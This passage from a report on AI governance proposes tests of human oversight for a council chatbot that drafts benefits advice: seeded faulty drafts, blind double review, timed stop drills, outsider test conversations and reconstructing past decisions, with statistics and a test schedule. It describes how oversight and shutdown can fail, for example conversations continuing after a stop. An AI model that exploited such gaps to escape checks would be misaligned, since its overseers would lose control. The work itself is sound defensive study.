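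The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults get through. If advisers found 35 real faults in the same month, and these were 70% of the total, the drafts contained about 50 and about 15 reached users. With the interval of 55% to 82%, between 8 and 29 could have reached users. This estimate assumes that the real faults were as easy to spot as the seeded ones.

The overall catch rate depends on the mix of planted faults. If half the seeded drafts contained obvious slips and half contained errors about the rules, 28 catches could mean 19 slips (95%) and nine rule errors (45%). The council should report the two rates separately, because planting more slips would raise the average.

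Individual scores need even more caution. If five advisers share the 40 drafts equally, each sees eight. An adviser who catches five of the eight has a rate of 63%, with an interval from 31% to 86%. That range is too wide to justify a warning or a bonus, but it is a reason to give her more test cases.

### Realism, fairness and safety

Seeded drafts should come from real failures, with new names, dates and circumstances. The council should add an equal number of invented drafts that have no faults. Otherwise, advisers may learn that an unfamiliar type of case reference means a fault, and the council won't see how many good answers the advisers spoil. Eighty test drafts a month, at six minutes each, would take the advisers eight hours. Every few months, the independent checker can ask them to guess which drafts were tests. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate is no longer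 reliable.

Staff should know that the council uses seeded cases and why, but not when. They should hear the result soon after each one, and time spent on tests should count as work. If someone misses a seeded case, the council should review their working conditions before considering discipline, as it should after a real mistake. Staff should also agree in advance how often they will face invented conversations about suicide or abuse, which can be as distressing as real ones.

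Threat image projection (TIP) can add a fake knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag because the image cannot hurt anyone. A wrong deadline in a draft reply could harm a real user, so every draft seeded with an error must be for an invented user. The sending software should block any message from a test case, even if the adviser approves it, and the council must leave test cases out of its statistics. In a live test, a coordinator must be ready to stop an adviser from sending an ambulance to an invented user, and to end the test if a real emergency arrives.

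### Blind double review

Seeded errors test whether overseers catch the faults that someone thought to plant. To check for other faults, the council can have two reviewers judge the same conversations independently, as in calibration. The EDPS also describes a sequential form, in which a second person confirms or challenges the first decision, but that would not give two independent verdicts to compare.

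Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 conversations. The subject expert confirms 12 faults that the first reviewer found and ten that the second found, of which eight are the same. Together they found 14. The second reviewer caught eight of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If she catches two-thirds of all faults, her ten imply a total of about:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

So about one fault escaped both reviewers. This method assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If both overlook the same subtle errors about the rules, the true number is higher, and only someone with better knowledge or different sources will find those errors.

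### Timed stop drills

In a stop drill, the independent checker gives an operator an invented report of a dangerous answer and starts a clock. The checker records when the operator decides to stop the chatbot, when the chatbot gives its last answer, and when the fallback page appears. The first drill should use a test copy of the service. Later drills should briefly stop the live service at a quiet hour, because a stop button that works on the copy may still fail there.

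In a hypothetical drill, the operator presses the stop button after two minutes and new visitors see the fallback page immediately, but 11 open conversations continue for another 20 minutes. The council would not have learned this by checking that the button exists. At least one drill a year should take place at night, starting with a call to the on-call engineer, and another should test a deputy.

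### Test conversations by outsiders

People who did not build or run the service can test it by posing as residents. The council could invite advisers from another council, members of a tenants' group and people who speak the local language poorly. Each would start on the public website with an invented problem whose right answer the subject expert has confirmed. This tests the whole path, from the chatbot's first reply to the adviser's call.

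The audit of VioGén by Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence, shows the kind of problem that outsiders can uncover. According to Martínez Cristóbal, more than 80% of the victims interviewed were in shock, dissociation or terror when they reported, and had great difficulty understanding the questions. These women may not represent all victims. But if many victims give inaccurate answers, the formula will produce bad ratings, and the problem won't show up in agreement rates.

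Outsiders can also look for differences between groups. According to Martínez Garay and colleagues, from 2015 to 2021 women born abroad were killed after an earlier police report at a rate of 12.88 per million, compared with 2.48 per million for women born in Spain. The security ministry had said that VioGén rated women born abroad lower because they reported fewer new attacks. The deaths cast doubt on that explanation, but they don't prove that VioGén underrates these women, who also suffer more violence in general.

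### Reconstructing a past decision

In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) describes a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which version of the model was running, and whether intervention was possible at that moment. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts are lost unless the system records them at the time. Phiri's question suggests a useful test of oversight, though the discussion reflects the views of individual users, not Commission policy.

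The independent checker picks a decision from three months ago and gives the logs to somebody who was not involved. That person has one working day to establish:

- what the user wrote and what the chatbot drafted;
- which version and source documents the chatbot used;
- what the adviser's screen showed, including any alert;
- how many other cases were waiting;
- what the adviser could still change or stop;
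- what she decided, and the reason she gave at the time.

The reason has to be recorded when the decision is made, because people can easily adjust an explanation once they know the outcome. The chosen cases should include some in which nobody intervened. Even a complete log cannot show what the adviser took in, and a log doesn't help if nobody examines it, as happened with Uber's recordings of its test drivers.

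### A proposed test schedule

The intervals and thresholds below are a proposal, and they supplement the initial pass test for new operators. The council should set its own before it sees any results, and tighten them where a mistake could cause someone to lose their home.

| Test | How often | To pass | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded drafts | 40 faulty and 40 sound a month, assessed every three months | At least 80% of faulty drafts caught; no more than 10% of sound drafts spoiled | Retrain, improve the screen or reduce the workload; retest within a month |
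| Blind double review | 200 conversations every three months | Each reviewer catches at least 70% of the faults the other found | Revise the criteria and check recent reviews |
| Stop drill | Every three months, once a year at night | Last answer within five minutes of the report | Repair at once and repeat within a week |
| Outsiders' conversations | 20 every three months, at varied hours | Every emergency reaches an adviser within five minutes or, at night, gets a working emergency number | Restrict the chatbot until the cause is fixed |
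| Reconstruction | Two decisions every three months | All six points established within a working day | Change what the system records |

A pass on the seeded drafts is still uncertain, because if advisers catch 96 of 120, exactly 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 86%. But a single failed stop drill proves that the procedure can fail. The council therefore shouldn't combine the results into one score, because a good catch rate could hide a broken stop button.

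### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux's proposal to rotate supervisors belongs to a broader scheme for keeping oversight honest, which he calls "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens have good reason to trust a government when its institutions anticipate error and self-interest, for example through elections and courts. Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI. The EDPS lists his six principles:

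1. **Justification.** The organisation explains in a detailed report why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
2. **Periodic mandates.** Supervisors such as auditors serve limited terms or rotate.
3. **Collective decisions.** Several people or bodies share the supervision.
4. **Limited institutional competence.** Each body has a narrow mandate, so none can monopolise decisions.
5. **Justiciability and accountability.** People can challenge the organisation in court.
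6. **Transparency.** The organisation discloses how the oversight works, whether it relies on AI, and how it performed in tests.

The council already follows some of these principles by separating the owner from the independent checker. It could follow the sixth by publishing its catch rates and giving researchers access to suitable data. Eticas asked for the data behind VioGén and never received them, so it had to work from a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners.

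One objection is that rotation removes people just as they become good at the job, and shared decisions take more of everyone's time. A small council could reserve these measures for appeals and emergencies, and share an auditor with neighbouring councils. If it lacks the resources to check whether its oversight of a dangerous kind of answer works, it has a good reason to stop the chatbot from giving answers of that kind.

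Another objection is that if an auditor checks the advisers, somebody should check the auditor, and so on without end. Seeded errors help because the correct answers are known in advance, so an auditor can count how many errors the advisers miss without knowing more about benefits than they do. The chain of checks can also extend outside the organisation, because the auditor reports to councillors, voters can remove the councillors, and a user can go to court.

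Neither answer is complete, because the expert who writes the seeded cases may misunderstand the rule, and voters rarely study catch rates. The EDPS warns that institutionalised distrust may fail if an organisation's norms are biased, since adding more people who share those norms would not correct the bias. Laux himself says the approach cannot guarantee risk-free AI systems, and calls it "a general scaffolding" for local arrangements.

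### When to narrow, redesign or withdraw the system

Tests sometimes show that better oversight won't be enough. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations.

An organisation should narrow what a system does when people can oversee only part of it. One sign of this is that harm regularly occurs before anyone can act. The EDPS gives the example of police arresting suspects identified by an automated system, then releasing them after a human check that came too late to prevent the arrest. Another sign is a queue that stays too long for careful checking even after the organisation has added all the staff it can afford.

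A redesign is better than more training when overseers keep correcting the same fault, or when trained people with enough time still cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. If advisers miss most errors about the rules because the screen doesn't show the rule, another training course will help little. A redesign is also better if they reject sound drafts as often as faulty ones, because their intervention then causes delay without improving safety.

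An organisation needs to withdraw a system whose purpose or scientific basis is flawed. The EDPS says organisations should reject outright problematic systems such as emotion recognition in recruitment, and that the law must prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights. An organisation should also withdraw a lawful system if, even with oversight, users fare worse with it than they would without it.

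The council can make that comparison for its 700 monthly drafts about appeal deadlines. Suppose 3% of them, or 21, contain a wrong date. If advisers catch 70%, about six wrong dates reach users each month. If the same advisers made only two such mistakes a month when they worked out every deadline themselves, they would have to catch more than 90% of the chatbot's errors to do as well as before. Until they can, the chatbot should stop drafting these answers. Ordinary software could calculate the date from the decision letter for an adviser to confirm, but the council would need to test that arrangement too.
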